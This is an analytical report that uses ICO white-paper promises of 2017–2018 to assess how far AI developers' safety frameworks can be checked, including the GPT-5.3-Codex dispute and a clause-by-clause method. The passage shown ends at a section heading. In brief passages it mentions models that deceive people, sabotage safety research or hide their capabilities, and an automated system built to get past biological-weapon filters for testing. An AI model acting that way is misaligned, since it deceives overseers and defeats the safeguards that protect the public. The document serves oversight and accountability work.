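# Verifying AI developers' safety promises: lessons from the initial coin offerings of 2017 and 2018

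## Token sales and AI safety frameworks: promises made before results

An initial coin offering (ICO), or token sale, is a public sale of newly created digital tokens to fund a project, usually before its product exists. Thousands of projects raised money this way in 2017 and 2018, and most could show buyers only a description of software they intended to write. A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. It also largely describes future technical work, including tests the developer will run and precautions it will take if the results are bad.

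With both token sales and AI safety frameworks, outsiders have to decide how far to believe a promise before they can see results. The token boom is over, and researchers have examined its documents and code to count what the sellers delivered. The record on AI is much shorter. The oldest safety frameworks date from September 2023, and California law has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks only since January 2026.

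### How a token sale worked

*Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a legal study of the largest token sales of 2017, explains such sales with an analogy to vending machines. Suppose Coca-Cola had paid for its first vending machines by selling tokens that the machines would one day accept. The buyers would own no part of the company. Their tokens would gain value if the machines were built and people wanted the drink, and would lose value if the company issued many more tokens. In an actual token sale, both the tokens and the equivalent of the vending machines are software.

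The seller usually began with a white paper, which described the planned technology, the token's rules and the use of the money. Most countries had no rule specific to token sales that set what it had to contain. Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2018), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, studied 1,520 sales and found that 86 percent of sellers published a white paper and 42 percent gave a budget. Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues (2019), in *The ICO Gold Rush*, read 1,042 white papers. More than half gave neither a minimum nor a maximum fundraising target, and an outside auditor had certified the facts in none of them. They explain the practice by its history. The first buyers, in their account, tended to know the programmers personally and could do without a prospectus, and the habit of selling without one survived after the buyers had become strangers.

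Developers often published a roadmap, a dated or ordered list of things they said they would build, in the white paper or alongside it. The SEC, the US securities regulator, told buyers in its cautionary *Investor Bulletin* of July 2017 to check the white paper or roadmap for the rights a token carried. Little held developers to the dates. Howell and colleagues mention a few projects, including Golem, that locked up some tokens until the work reached a stated milestone. Without such a lock, a missed date had no automatic consequence.

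A token was an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies so that nobody has to trust a single company with it. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain that anyone can usually inspect, contained the token's rules and carried them out automatically. Most sellers used Ethereum, a blockchain designed to run such programs, and many started from a standard template. According to Cohney and colleagues, a seller could create a new token with as few as fifty lines of code by choosing a name, a ticker symbol and the number of units. A working token was therefore no evidence that the seller could build the network that was supposed to accept it.

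In 43 percent of the sales that Howell and colleagues studied, the seller first held a presale, usually at a discount, which could pay for promotion and test demand. In the public round, a buyer sent cryptocurrency, most often Ethereum's own currency, ether, to the seller's blockchain address. The smart contract sent back tokens, or returned the payment if the buyer had missed out. The seller could not interfere once the contract was running. The average sale lasted 40 days, but the sale of the Basic Attention Token raised $35 million in 24 seconds.

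The last step was a listing on an exchange, a platform for trading tokens. A listing let buyers sell their tokens long before any product existed, and it let people who never meant to use the product speculate on its prospects. About half of the completed sales in the same sample had led to a listing by November 2018.

Code could enforce some promises, such as a limit on the number of tokens, for as long as nobody could change the smart contract, but it could not make the seller build the product. For that, buyers needed the law, and legal scholars differ on how far it protected them. Cohney and colleagues doubt that buying a token on the strength of a white paper usually made a contract in the traditional sense, because many white papers kept to the future tense and blurred what the seller promised with what it merely hoped for. They allow that consumer, advertising or securities law might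 fill the gap. Zetzsche and colleagues argue more firmly that people who make a commitment to the public and take money for it must keep it or face liability, whatever technology they use.

The disagreement mattered less in practice, because buyers had to find someone to sue. More than two thirds of the white papers that Zetzsche and colleagues read gave no usable contact details for the issuer, and only about 35 percent named the law that applied. The SEC warned that the money was hard to trace because sales often bypassed banks, and that the people who held it might be abroad. Fraud law did cover token sellers, and the SEC had begun to bring cases by the end of 2017, so Howell and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that no legal safeguards stopped a seller from absconding with the proceeds.

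### The size of the boom

The *4th ICO / STO Report* (2019), by PwC's strategy consulting arm, Strategy&, counts 552 successful sales in 2017, which raised $7.0 billion, and 1,132 in 2018, which raised $19.7 billion. Cohney and colleagues, using a different tracking site, count 453 sales and $6.58 billion for 2017, then 684 sales and $17.47 billion for the first half of 2018 alone. Both sets of figures show very fast growth up to the middle of 2018. After that, by Strategy&'s count, both the number of sales and the amount raised fell sharply.

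Two very large sales distort these totals. EOS, a blockchain project, raised $4.1 billion and the messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion, together about 30 percent of the PwC figure for 2018. EOS had been selling since June 2017, so the 2018 total includes some money raised the year before. The median sale was far smaller, at $7.4 million among the 580 for which Howell and colleagues could find the amount. Zetzsche and colleagues give a much higher estimate for the whole market, $50 billion or more, by assuming that half of the sales with missing data raised nothing and the other half raised an average sum. They call that assumption arbitrary themselves, so the lower totals are safer to use.

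### What a safety framework promises

The first frameworks were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, describes what the three share. Each names the severe risks it covers, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or carry out AI research without people. For these risks, the developer describes capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could enable catastrophic harm, and commits to checking whether its models are approaching them.

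The core of a framework is a conditional promise. For biological weapons, for example, the developer tests whether a model could give real help to someone trying to make one. It promises to add stronger safeguards if the results approach the threshold. These include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and barriers against misuse in the product. METR notes that the tests are to take place during training, before release and after it, and that they should draw out everything the model can do, because an incomplete test could make a dangerous model look safe. The three companies made a weaker commitment on outside oversight, stating only that they intended to explore it.

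A framework covers all of a developer's most capable models. The evidence about each model appears in its system card, a report the developer publishes with the model that describes its test results and safeguards. A reader who wants to check whether a developer followed its framework will normally start with the system card, but the developer wrote both documents and chose what to include in the card.

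Developers also keep the right to amend their frameworks. The usual reason, given by METR, is that companies learn more about the risks and about testing as they go. It is a fair reason, and Cohney and colleagues make a similar argument about tokens, that no enterprise can work for long under rules that can never change. They add that when one side can change the terms, the other side carries the risk. For example, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a campaign group, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework. But it also describes version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a walk-back of earlier commitments to pause, and urges Anthropic to reverse the change. Whether or not the change was justified, it makes compliance harder to check. Anyone comparing conduct with a framework has to use the version in force at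 the time, and has to ask separately whether the developer weakened a promise before it fell due.

### From voluntary commitments to law

AI developers' safety promises began as voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their systems before release, partly with outside experts. Companies began publishing their own safety frameworks that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Publication is the easiest of these promises to check, and the results were mixed. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, records that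 IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, without a framework for severe risks.

Legislators then adopted the form that the companies had developed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and finds the same four duties in all of them: have a framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. The bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the stricter ones failed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into duties backed by penalties. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. CSIS reports that a federal executive order of June 2026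 created only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release.

The California law still lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. This gives their earlier voluntary frameworks a legal weight they did not have when developers wrote them, and it gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### The two settings side by side

| | Token sale, 2017–2018 | AI safety framework |
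|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Thousands of start-ups and groups of programmers, many hard to identify | A dozen or so well-known AI developers |
| Who relies on it | Token buyers | Customers, investors, governments and the general public |
| Who is harmed if it fails | Buyers, up to the sum they paid | Potentially anyone, including people who bought nothing |
| When the promisor is paid | At the sale, before the product exists | Continuously, by customers and investors, with no payment tied to the promise |
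| What an outsider can inspect | The white paper, payments on the blockchain and, in most cases, the token's code | The framework, the system card and the behavior of released models |

Some of these differences make it easier to hold AI developers to their promises. A court or regulator knows where to find OpenAI or Google, whereas most token buyers did not know where to find the seller. AI developers also have continuing businesses to protect, while a token seller had the money on the day the sale closed. That incentive may be weak, though, because customers pay for what a model can do, and few could tell whether the developer had run a particular safety test on it. Researchers could calculate a meaningful failure rate from thousands of token sales, but a dozen AI developers are too few for that.

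The largest difference between token sales and safety frameworks is the harm a broken promise can cause. Token buyers could lose only the price of their tokens, but a failed safety promise can injure people who never used the model or read the framework. A refund, the natural remedy for a token buyer, would not help these people because they bought nothing, and they have no contract to sue on. Broken safety promises are also harder to detect. When a token project failed, the product did not appear, and everyone could eventually see that. A developer that skips a promised test may still release a model that works well, and outsiders cannot tell that it skipped the test unless something goes wrong.

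The remaining method is inspection. Token code was mostly public, but Howell and colleagues found it on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for only 53 percent of their sample. An Ethereum token's compiled program was always on the blockchain, but in a machine language that few people can read. The code also governed only the token, so it could show whether the seller had kept a power to create more units, but not whether anyone was building the promised network. Even so, it was hard evidence, which the seller had not written to persuade readers, and anyone with the skill could study it.

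Outsiders have much less evidence of that kind about AI. Anyone can prompt a released model, and some developers publish the weights, which lets outside researchers run their own tests. But developers keep their internal tests, unreleased models and security arrangements private. Many of the promises in a framework concern these things, and an outsider can check them only with the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand the records.

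## How often token projects delivered what they promised

Someone who cannot inspect a project can look at how similar projects turned out. For token sales, the best measure would be the share of roadmap items that sellers completed on time, but the main studies of the boom did not check roadmaps date by date. Researchers instead used signs that were easier to collect, such as a product on sale, a working website or a recent tweet. Their estimates of the failure rate range from 21 to 71 percent, and much of the difference comes from which sign they used.

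### Products on the market

The accounting firm EY came closest to measuring delivery. In December 2017 it examined the year's largest sales, which had collected 87 percent of the money raised, and in 2018 it revisited the same 141 projects. EY's *Initial Coin Offerings (ICOs)* (2018) used the websites and original white papers of 86 projects to classify each as an idea, a prototype or a working product, which EY defined as one that the company had begun to sell. At the end of 2017, 84 percent were still ideas, 11 percent had a prototype and 5 percent had a working product. In the 2018 follow-up, 71 percent were ideas, 16 percent had a prototype and 13 percent had a working product. A project that had not begun to sell anything could hardly have completed its roadmap, so at most roughly 13 percent could have delivered in full by then.

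Twenty-five projects, or 29 percent, had a working product or a prototype. In its press release, EY at one point calls all 25 "companies with working products", but the study's percentages imply about 11 working products and 14 prototypes. EY also marked two of the 25 as having suspended development.

Even a finished product did not always give token buyers what they had paid for. A token was worth holding if customers needed it to use the product, but seven of the 25 projects also accepted ordinary money. DigiPulse, which offered a way to pass on cryptocurrency after death, announced that it would stop accepting its token altogether.

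### Signs of life

Other researchers asked only whether a project still existed. In February 2018 Fortune (2018) reported a count by the news site Bitcoin.com of 902 token sales from 2017. Of these, 142 had failed before raising money and 276 had failed afterwards, a total of 46 percent. Excluding projects that never raised money, and so had no buyers to disappoint, the failure rate was 36 percent. Bitcoin.com classed another 113 projects as "semi-failed", in some cases because the team had disappeared from public view.

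In *Digital Tulips?*, Benedetti and Kostovetsky (2018) used Twitter activity to estimate how many token projects survived after their sales. They collected 4,003 planned and completed sales, dropped the 1,613 that had not finished by the end of April 2018, and estimated survival for 1,554 of the rest. They assumed that a project was dead if its official Twitter account posted nothing in the fifth month after the sale. On that assumption, 44.2 percent survived.

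That average combines very different projects. Of the 440 whose tokens reached an exchange, 16 percent had gone silent. Of the 420 that reported raising money but had no listing, 52 percent had. Of the remaining 694, which had neither reported raising money nor obtained a listing, 83 percent were silent. But more than half of those 694 had never opened a Twitter account, and Benedetti and Kostovetsky think that most of them never got past early planning. Without those 694, about two thirds of the projects were still tweeting. By the same estimate, only 11 percent of the funds went to projects that fell silent.

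Because a project can keep working after it stops tweeting, Howell and colleagues used a stricter test for failure. They recorded a project as failed in November 2018 only if it had no active website, its token did not appear on the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap, and internet searches found no other trace of it. Thirty percent of their 1,520 projects met all three conditions. In 254 cases the seller had not completed the sale, so the rate among projects that took buyers' money may have been lower. However, a project with nothing more than an active website did not count as failed. The researchers also found that the median project had three people naming it as their employer on LinkedIn in November 2018 and four in July 2019.

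The longest follow-up, the peer-reviewed *What determines success in initial coin offerings?* (Roosenboom, van der Kolk and de Jong, 2020), checked in November 2019 on 472 projects that had each raised more than $50,000 by the end of 2017. Seventy-nine percent still had a working website. Since September, 51 percent of projects with Twitter accounts had posted, and 46 percent of projects with code on GitHub had updated it. Of the 312 tokens that CoinMarketCap had once tracked, 59 percent had either fallen below a tenth of their sale price or dropped off the site.

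### Why the figures differ

| Study | Projects checked | Date of check | What counted as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, from Bitcoin.com | 902 | February 2018 | Failed before or after raising money | 46% |
| Benedetti and Kostovetsky | 1,554 | Fifth month after each sale | No tweets that month | 56% |
| EY | 86 | 2018 | No prototype or product | 71% |
| Howell and colleagues | 1,520 | November 2018 | No website, price listing or other trace | 30% |
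| Roosenboom and colleagues | 472 | November 2019 | Website offline | 21% |
| Roosenboom and colleagues | 312 | November 2019 | Token delisted or below a tenth of its sale price | 59% |

Roosenboom and colleagues took both figures from the same projects on the same date, so the choice of measure alone can nearly triple the failure rate. The choice of measure also explains an apparent conflict between EY and Benedetti and Kostovetsky. EY looked at the sales that had raised the most money and found the highest failure rate of all, while Benedetti and Kostovetsky found that well-funded projects mostly stayed active. Both findings can be true because a project with millions in the bank could keep up a website, a staff and a Twitter account for years without finishing its product.

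Roosenboom and colleagues note that sellers generally expected to launch one to two years after the sale. When EY counted products in 2018, many of the projects from late 2017 had been under way for less than a year, so some of the 71 percent had probably not missed any deadline. EY still considered the result poor because it would expect a much larger share of venture-backed software start-ups to have a working early product within a year, though it gave no figure for that comparison.

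Token prices are a weak guide to delivery and can understate it, since almost all tokens fell after the market peaked at the start of 2018, including those of teams that were still building. The survival figures, by contrast, are likely to be somewhat too high, because some projects vanished before anyone could count them. Roosenboom and colleagues had to leave out 52 of their original 682 sales for lack of information, often because the sellers had deleted their websites and accounts. Benedetti and Kostovetsky searched by hand for sales completed before 2017 and found 96, half of which were missing from all five of the databases they used.

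A
 single project can succeed by one measure and fail by another, as Filecoin did. Its developer, Protocol Labs, planned a market in which people would rent out spare computer storage and be paid in Filecoin tokens. It raised about $52 million in a presale and another $153.8 million from the public between August 10 and September 7, 2017. Buyers received a right to tokens that Protocol Labs would deliver once the network was working. Howell and colleagues describe Filecoin as one of the more successful sales, and by November 2018 the company had grown from about 20 employees to about 100. But buyers still had no tokens in September 2019, and the network didn't open until October 2020, about three years after the sale rather than the usual one to two. Until then, Filecoin would have counted as a success if judged by signs of activity but a failure if judged by delivery.

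### What predicted survival

Howell and colleagues also found that failure was less common when the seller had published a white paper, given a budget for the money, set tokens aside to reward contributors, or restricted how soon insiders could sell their own tokens. It was also less common when the token had a use in the planned product and when the founder had a background in computer science. Earlier backing from venture capitalists was associated with a failure rate 5 to 10 percentage points lower. Founders who had started a company before later had staffs about 50 percent larger.

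Some of these features would be harder for a dishonest seller to adopt. A founder who cannot sell tokens for two years has a reason to keep working, and a venture capital firm has usually looked at the business before investing. A budget is only a few lines of text, so its link with survival more likely reflects the kind of team that bothers to write one.

Public code had one of the larger effects. Among 451 tokens that had traded for at least 90 days, projects with code on GitHub were about 12 percentage points less likely to have failed. But the researchers collected the GitHub data in July 2019, after recording the failures, and some dead projects may have taken their code down by then. Roosenboom and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether a project had a GitHub page before its sale. Projects that did were more likely to succeed on some of the five measures, but not all.

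These are correlations, and Howell and colleagues tried to show causation only for exchange listings. Exchanges charged high fees, so a rise in cryptocurrency prices just after a sale could determine whether a seller could afford to be listed. The researchers used price movements in Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum that token sellers hardly used, to identify listings that depended on this luck. In the months when prices were highest, a listing led to much larger staffs by 2019. Some of the projects that looked well run in hindsight had therefore benefited from selling their tokens at a good time.

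### Whether the content of white papers predicted results

Projects that published a white paper were more likely to survive, but most sellers published one, so buyers needed to know whether the content was informative. Research on this is mixed. The largest study, *Unpacking the black box of ICO white papers* (Thewissen, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022), used a program to sort every sentence in 5,210 white papers into one of 30 topics, such as blockchain technology, the roadmap or legal risks. It then tested whether the mix of topics helped to predict the outcome of the sale.

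The topics a project wrote about helped to predict whether it issued tokens, how much money it raised and how quickly its token reached an exchange. Successful sellers gave more space to technical detail. The link mostly disappeared once a token was trading. Security was the only topic related to the token's return on the first day or over six months, and projects that wrote more about it tended to stay listed for longer.

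The result for returns is weaker evidence against white papers than it seems. If buyers had read a white paper and paid a price that reflected it, its content would not predict later price changes even if it were accurate. Thewissen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They did not measure whether sellers built what they had described, but they did show that the content of white papers predicted who would raise money better than it predicted what happened to the token afterwards.

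There is more direct evidence that sellers exaggerated. Momtaz (2019), in *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard*, argued that they had a reason to overstate the quality of their projects, because no institution verified their statements beforehand or punished them when exaggerations were discovered. In the journal version, published two years later, Momtaz analyzed white papers with language-analysis software and found that sellers exaggerated systematically. Cohney and colleagues audited fifty large sales and found that white papers did not reliably describe the tokens' own code.

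### Whether the failure rate carries over to AI developers

The reason to expect similar results from AI developers is their incentives. Momtaz's explanation is that sellers exaggerate when they gain from looking good and nobody checks, even if they aren't crooks. Both conditions largely hold for AI developers, which write their own frameworks and system cards and collect revenue whether or not they keep their safety promises. California's penalties make the two cases less alike, but a penalty deters little if outsiders cannot detect the breach.

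One objection to this comparison is that token sellers were much less trustworthy than AI developers. *Trust, but verify*, a study of 5,935 token sales, presents evidence that some sellers deliberately misrepresented their projects to attract naive buyers. BGR's *Non-Bombshell Report Finds 4 Out Of Every 5 ICOs Are A Scam* reports an estimate that 80 percent of sales were scams. Tiny teams with no earlier product ran many of the rest. The leading AI developers are lasting businesses with reputations to protect, and they have several features associated with survival among token projects, including experienced founders and outside investors.

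Fraud doesn't explain enough of the record to support this reply, however, because capable and honest teams also promised more than they could deliver on time. Scams were numerous, but they took only a small part of the money, if a project's silence is a fair sign that it was a scam. Even among the best-funded projects, EY found few finished products after a year. Protocol Labs, an established company with reputable investors, kept its buyers waiting for three years.

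How far that applies to an AI developer depends on the promise. Filecoin was late with something that nobody had yet built. Some safety promises are similar, such as a commitment to develop safeguards for a level of capability that no model has reached, and the token record is a good reason to doubt any date attached to them. Others concern things the developer can already do, such as running an existing test before release or publishing the result. Technical difficulty is a poor excuse for breaking those promises, and the token studies provide almost no evidence of how often solvent companies break them.

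Reputation also gives a company less reason to keep a safety promise than to deliver a product. A token seller that wanted a successful business had to build what it had promised, whereas an AI developer can prosper while neglecting safety promises that add cost or delay a release. The survival tests in these studies therefore wouldn't show whether AI developers had kept their safety promises. Every leading developer has a website, employees and a product on sale, so it would pass all the survival tests even if it had never run any of the safety tests in its framework.

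For these reasons, no percentage from the token sales can be used to estimate how often AI developers will break their safety promises. The 71 percent figure refers to unfinished products at start-ups about a year after they raised money, while a safety framework contains many promises, some of which never fall due because no model reaches the threshold. The record justifies giving little weight to the mere publication of a detailed document, and more to things that are hard to fake, such as work that outsiders can examine before they have to rely on it. It also shows that whoever checks a promise needs to settle in advance what counts as keeping it and by what date. Otherwise, two careful people could reach opposite conclusions about a safety framework, as they could have about Filecoin in 2019.

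## Sorting a safety framework into claims that can be checked

In February 2026 OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed about whether OpenAI had followed a clause of a safety framework, mainly because they interpreted the clause differently. Someone could have settled its meaning before the model came out.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, in case such a model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.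 Because California law now made the framework binding, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its promise.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause. It called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the system card it had published with the model. There it had explained that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson cited the judgment of internal experts and proxy evaluations, which test for something related to the ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

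The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

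On the Midas Project's reading, anyone could see that the clause applied, because Altman had announced the cyber rating himself. OpenAI read the clause as also requiring a second condition, which only OpenAI could judge, using tests it admitted were indirect. OpenAI may have meant the clause that way from the start. But it explained this on the day it released the product, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was clarifying its original meaning or choosing one that suited the release. On timing, at least, the Midas Project has the better argument.

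### Which document contains the promise

Since that dispute, OpenAI has published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it now designates as its framework under California law. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The two frameworks can define catastrophic risk differently, so a checker has to note which one a clause comes from.

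The newer framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each category except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 1 model adds little to what a search engine offers, a tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and a tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

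*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework as committing OpenAI to a tier in every category and to particular safeguards for each tier. The framework's wording is looser: OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and fits its safeguards to a model "as appropriate", without listing which safeguards go with which tier. Those qualifiers matter for the Midas Project's later complaint, in September 2026, that OpenAI had published no tiers for its new models.

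Anthropic often revises its main policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond it. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also provides for regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same conditional commitments at its core that METR found in the early policies of all three companies, so a checker can sort it in the same way.

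### Six kinds of statement

ICO white papers often mixed promises with hopes. A checker can separate the two in a safety framework by splitting it into single statements and labeling each by kind. The kind determines what evidence would count against the statement and when that evidence would exist.

A statement of present fact describes how things stand when the developer publishes it. For example, OpenAI writes that it encrypts the weights of unreleased models. Evidence that could disprove this, such as system settings and access logs, already exists at the time of publication, but only inside the company.

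The evidence for a report of past conduct already exists but may be disappearing. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built an automated system to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. It compared the system with outside hackers who had competed for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of filters. Anthropic said the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. An auditor could use the test records to confirm or refute that for as long as Anthropic keeps them.

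An opinion is harder to refute. Anthropic believes that its current methods are enough to make the case that its models pose a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. A later disaster would not prove that Anthropic had been insincere, because unlikely things happen. Better evidence against such a claim would be an internal document from the time showing that the people responsible had concluded otherwise, or an error in the facts behind the opinion.

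Unlike the first three kinds of claim, a commitment can't be checked on the day the developer makes it. An unconditional commitment applies whatever happens, so the checker only has to wait for the deadline. For example, Anthropic has committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a gap of seven months would break that commitment. Without a deadline, outsiders could never say that the developer had failed, because it might still deliver later.

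A conditional commitment applies only after some trigger. For example, OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. To show a breach, a checker needs evidence that the risk was too high and that OpenAI released the model anyway. That evidence may not exist for years, or ever if no model reaches the trigger.

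A goal is a result the developer says it will try to achieve. Missing it breaks no promise, but a checker can still compare the result with the target. Evidence that the company never tried would show that its stated intention was false. Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress on them publicly. As of October 19, 2026, five were open. Anthropic aimed to automate its investigations of cyberattacks and centralize records of its own AI development by January 1, 2027, and to complete many security improvements by July 1. The other two goals were to publish policy papers by December 15, 2026 and January 15, 2027. It had completed several earlier goals and retired one on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

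A developer can also change a promise from one kind to another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that conditional commitment with goals, reports and some narrower conditional commitments. Both versions discuss the same dangers, so a reader who compared only the dangers covered would miss the change.

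Some sentences fit none of these kinds because they only give the developer permission. All three sentences in OpenAI's section on outside experts use "may", as in "We may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI could consult nobody without contradicting any of them, so a checker should leave such sentences off the list.

### What to record about each clause

Seven details are enough to turn most clauses into something a checker can test. The last column fills them in for Anthropic's Risk Reports.

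| Field | What to write down | Entry for Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to act | Anthropic, whose chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report |
| Action | What they have to do | Publish an assessment of the risks from its models |
| Trigger | What has to happen first, and who decides that it has | None |
| Deadline | The latest permitted date | Six months after the previous report |
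| Evidence | What would show success or failure, and who has it | The report and its publication date, both public |
| Exceptions | What excuses the developer | Anthropic may black out text for reasons such as law, trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but has to disclose each redaction |
| Who may amend | Who can change the clause or decide what it means | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them; the officer also interprets the policy |

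A checker would have had trouble stating the trigger in the disputed OpenAI clause. Writing down "high cyber risk" would have raised the question of whether autonomy mattered too, and anyone could have asked OpenAI that before February.

The exceptions need the closest reading because they can change what counts as a breach. For example, Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or else to track and report noteworthy departures. Weakening a safeguard would therefore break the promise only if the change was noteworthy and Anthropic failed to report it.

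### Ten clauses from the current texts

The next table applies the method to ten clauses from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's policy and Roadmap. "Yes" in the last column means an outsider could detect a breach or false statement from public material alone.

| Developer | Clause | Kind | What would count against it | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypts the weights of unreleased models | Present fact | System settings that show unencrypted weights | No |
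| Anthropic | Its automated attacks matched or beat the best human entry in 24 of 24 comparisons | Past conduct | Test records with a different result | No |
| Anthropic | Its methods suffice to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low | Opinion | Internal documents that show it believed otherwise | No |
| Anthropic | Will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Unconditional commitment | More than six months without a report | Yes |
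| OpenAI | Will decide every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models | Unconditional commitment | No internal record of a decision | No |
| OpenAI | Will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk | Conditional commitment | An internal finding of unacceptable risk, followed by release without enough added protection | No |
| OpenAI | Will publish and justify material changes to the framework within 30 days | Conditional commitment | An important change with no published explanation after 30 days | Yes |
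| Anthropic | Will publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and log the differences | Conditional commitment | A late version, or a change missing from the log | Yes |
| Anthropic | Will delay highly capable models until it can make a strong case for safety, if it has a clear lead | Conditional commitment | Proof of the lead, and no delay despite a weak case | No |
| Anthropic | Aims to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by December 15, 2026 | Goal | No proposal by that date | Yes |

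Outsiders can check four of the ten claims. The ten cover all six kinds of claim but are not a random sample, so they do not show what share of all the frameworks' claims outsiders can check. All four checkable claims are about publishing a document. The other six are about security, test results, private beliefs and release decisions, which have much more to do with whether a model is safe.

An outsider can check even the four only in part. OpenAI decides which changes to its framework are material, so an outsider could prove a breach only if the change was plainly important. A published Risk Report may also be inaccurate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report, and an outsider can compare that list with the published versions of the policy. Checking most of the report's claims about unreleased models and internal monitoring would require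 inside access.

### How the sorting goes wrong

#### Undefined terms

A clause can include a number and still be ambiguous. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI compressed two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive, which would not necessarily double the speed of improvement. Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity in April 2026.

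Anthropic chose the first meaning, and the current version gives an example. If in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double that rate would contain two normal years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to cover a case it had missed, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It made both changes in dated revisions of the policy, whereas OpenAI had put its clarification about GPT-5.3-Codex in a system card.

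#### Triggers the developer judges

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the same threshold, and if the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can decide whether the second condition is met. The trust can also request a review at any time, which makes the clause less dependent on management.

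Such judgments are difficult even for a developer acting in good faith. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A checker who hears nothing about a trigger therefore cannot assume it has not occurred. The developer may have decided the model fell just short, or may not have decided yet.

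Cautious behavior also does not prove that a trigger has occurred. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But since April the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when no clause requires it. The pause alone therefore does not show which commitment, if any, had come into force.

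#### Clauses that depend on rivals

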